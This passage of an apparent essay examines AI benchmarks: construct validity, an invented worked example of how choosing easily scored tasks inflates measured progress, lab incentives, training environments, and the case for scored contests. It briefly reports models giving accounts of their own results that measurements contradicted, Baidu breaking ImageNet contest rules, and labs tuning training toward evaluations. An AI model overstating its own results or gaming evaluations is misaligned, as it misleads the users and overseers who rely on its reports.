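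Raji and colleagues question whether these benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that they measure the ability they claim to measure. A high score on GLUE shows that a program can do the tasks in GLUE, but does not necessarily show that it understands language in general. The people who chose the tasks had no theory of language understanding that would connect the two. Averaging scores across tasks is also a problem, because some tasks require higher accuracy than others. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, whom they quote, observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

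Companies used benchmark scores as evidence of general intelligence. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder version of GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". This shows what the company told the public, but its engineers may have been less confident. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a wider version of the problem, in which scientists use benchmarks to justify claims the benchmarks were not designed to support.

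Raji and colleagues go further and argue that no dataset can measure general ability, which is probably too strict. A school exam also samples only a small part of a subject, but it is still informative if people who do well on it also do well elsewhere, and researchers can check whether the same is true of a benchmark. Microsoft's announcement has also held up better than Raji and colleagues might have expected, because language models of a related design did become general systems. But a SuperGLUE score alone could not have shown that this would happen.

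### An invented example of selection

Simple arithmetic shows how a choice of tests can mislead people even if every score is accurate. Suppose a program can score a fifth of all valuable tasks, but these tasks make up nine tenths of the tests because they are cheap to mark. A system succeeds at 60% of the scored tasks and 15% of the others. Its test result is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 15 = 55.5%. Across all valuable tasks, its success rate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 15 = 24%. A new version then succeeds at 90% of the scored tasks and 20% of the others:

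| | Scored tasks | Other tasks | Test result | All valuable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 15% | 55.5% | 24% |
| New version | 90% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Gain in points | 30 | 5 | 27.5 | 10 |

The system has improved, but by much less than the tests suggest. Anyone who judges by the tests will also overestimate how close it is to doing everything.

The same tests distort decisions about what to work on next. A gain of one percentage point on the scored tasks raises the test result by 0.9 points and the true figure by 0.2. The same gain on the other tasks raises the test result by 0.1 points and the true figure by 0.8. A manager who judges projects by the test result would therefore value the first gain nine times as highly as the second, although it raises the true figure by only a quarter as much.

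These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of valuable work a program can score. The size of the error also depends on transfer, which is how much practice on scored tasks improves a system at other tasks. If the system became equally good at both, even unbalanced tests would give the right result. A laboratory that expects strong transfer therefore has less reason to worry about the imbalance.

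The challenges that the computer scientist Raj Reddy set for AI in 1988 offer a rough historical parallel. Building a world-champion chess machine took less than ten years. When Mani reviewed the list 33 years later, a system that could learn from a physics textbook, or learn to assemble an appliance by watching a mechanic, was still far from complete. Mani suggests that one reason may be a focus on well-defined tasks, where progress is easier. The unfinished challenges may also just have been harder.

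### The same pressures inside AI companies

AI companies today have many of the same reasons as DARPA to prefer scored problems, and they also have products to sell. Most customers can't judge a training method, but they understand what a gold medal means. Mani notes that success at a grand challenge brings good press and public support. Publicity can also tempt companies to cheat. Raji and colleagues cite the Chinese company Baidu, which broke the rules of the ImageNet contest in 2015 and used the inflated result in its marketing.

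Code and mathematics now get the most attention, and both have excellent verifiers. Demand alone could explain the focus on code, since companies pay well for programming tools and AI laboratories use them in their own research. The focus on mathematics is stronger evidence that ease of scoring influences which problems laboratories choose. Very few customers need an Olympiad proof, but a proof has a definite standard of success and impresses people. Laboratories may also hope that training models on mathematics will improve their reasoning in other subjects, so publicity need not be the main motive.

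The demand for verifiers has created a market for training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or an office program, with tasks and an automatic way of scoring them. A model can attempt the tasks thousands of times without affecting real customers. Start-ups such as Mechanize and data suppliers such as Surge AI and Mercor build environments for AI laboratories. In September 2025 TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

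This trade could reduce the selection problem, because it brings automatic scoring to work that previously had none. But it also gives suppliers a reason to build whatever they can score convincingly. In a simulated shop, it is much easier to check whether the model ordered the right item than whether it gave the customer good advice.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever described how choosing training tasks with evaluations in mind can go wrong. Laboratories hardly had to choose what to train on when they mainly trained models to predict text, because they used nearly everything, but reinforcement learning requires them to choose tasks. Sutskever said researchers want their next model to look good at its launch, so they draw on the evaluations when designing its training. If the resulting skill doesn't generalize well, the model will excel at the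 evaluations and disappoint its users. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second programming bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career, because that student's success depended less on practice. His comparison is close to Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill, but it also explains how a laboratory might do so without intending to mislead anyone.

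His account is plausible and well informed, since he helped run OpenAI. But he presented it only as a possible explanation, and part of it rests on what he had heard about other companies. His company also depends on the idea that the field needs new research, which gives him a reason to stress the limits of current training. To test his account, an outsider would have to compare a laboratory's records of which environments it bought or built, and when, with the evaluations it published.

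Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Second Half* (2025) that the economy had changed far less than AI's benchmark scores would suggest. He calls this the utility problem and blames the benchmarks. In the "first half" of AI, researchers won fame by inventing methods that beat benchmarks. Yao thinks that they now have a general recipe, which combines text prediction, scale and reinforcement learning with reasoning, and that it solves new benchmarks so quickly that inventing another method, or simply a harder benchmark, achieves little.

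Yao traces this problem to two habits in testing. Most benchmarks give a model a task and leave it alone until it finishes, while a real assistant has to keep talking to the person it works for. Most also treat every task as separate. A software engineer who fixes 500 bugs in the same program gets better along the way, but a benchmark of 500 bugs usually makes the model start afresh each time and averages the results. A laboratory that relies on this benchmark has no reason to develop models that learn on the job. He concludes that deciding what to measure has become more important than finding new ways to train models.

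Yao thinks that reinforcement learning finally generalizes, while Sutskever thinks that models still don't generalize well enough. They agree that the choice of evaluations has steered research. Yao's economic evidence is weak, however, because even a very useful technology takes years to spread. Kapoor and colleagues would expect slow economic change whether or not the benchmarks were well chosen.

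### The case for scored problems

Without scores, the field might have believed more false claims. Before the 1987 speech contest, researchers could win a grant by talking confidently. Scores still expose exaggeration, as when Epoch AI's measurements contradicted two models' accounts of their own results. IBM kept promoting Watson in medicine for years, partly because no comparable test could quickly show whether Watson's advice was good.

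Benchmark scores can also overcome prejudice against a method. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that striking benchmark results began to change people's minds. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept the approach without ImageNet. His account is only one person's, but it is direct testimony that a benchmark influenced what researchers believed, and in this case the new belief was largely correct.

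*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, because people who can see their scores will eventually find programs that suit that test. Machine learning researchers instead put the data online. A program could then set a record by luck, without being better than the others. Suppose 1,000 equally good programs, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take a test of 1,000 questions and make independent errors. The standard deviation of their scores is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of them would score about 84%.

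*Position* (2026) argues that research should centre on ideas instead of benchmarks, and cites evidence that random variation can be larger than the improvements researchers report. This is a good reason to distrust a record that beats the last one by half a point, but AlexNet's lead of more than ten points was far too large for random variation to explain.

The skills can be valuable whatever they imply about general intelligence. Accurate speech recognition helps people with hearing loss, AlphaFold's predictions help biologists, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles a question that had been open since 1859. Hassabis looked for important problems with a clear objective. A laboratory that chooses problems this way can do a great deal of good without attempting most open-ended work.

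Well-designed contests can also reward breadth. Cohn warns in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* that competitions can "blinker the community" into solving whatever is easy to assess, but he thinks good design can help. In the General Video Game competition, for example, each program plays ten new games that only the organizers know, so entrants can't practise them beforehand, though every game still has an automatic score.

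Evaluators have started to test work that a program can't mark, as in METR's judgment tasks and the expert reviews that Kirgis and colleagues organized. These tests could correct the kind of error in the invented example, but experts have to read the results. A laboratory can use a programming benchmark to compare a hundred versions of a model overnight. It could not find enough experts to compare that many versions on research papers, so it will probably keep making most of its daily decisions with tests that a program can mark.
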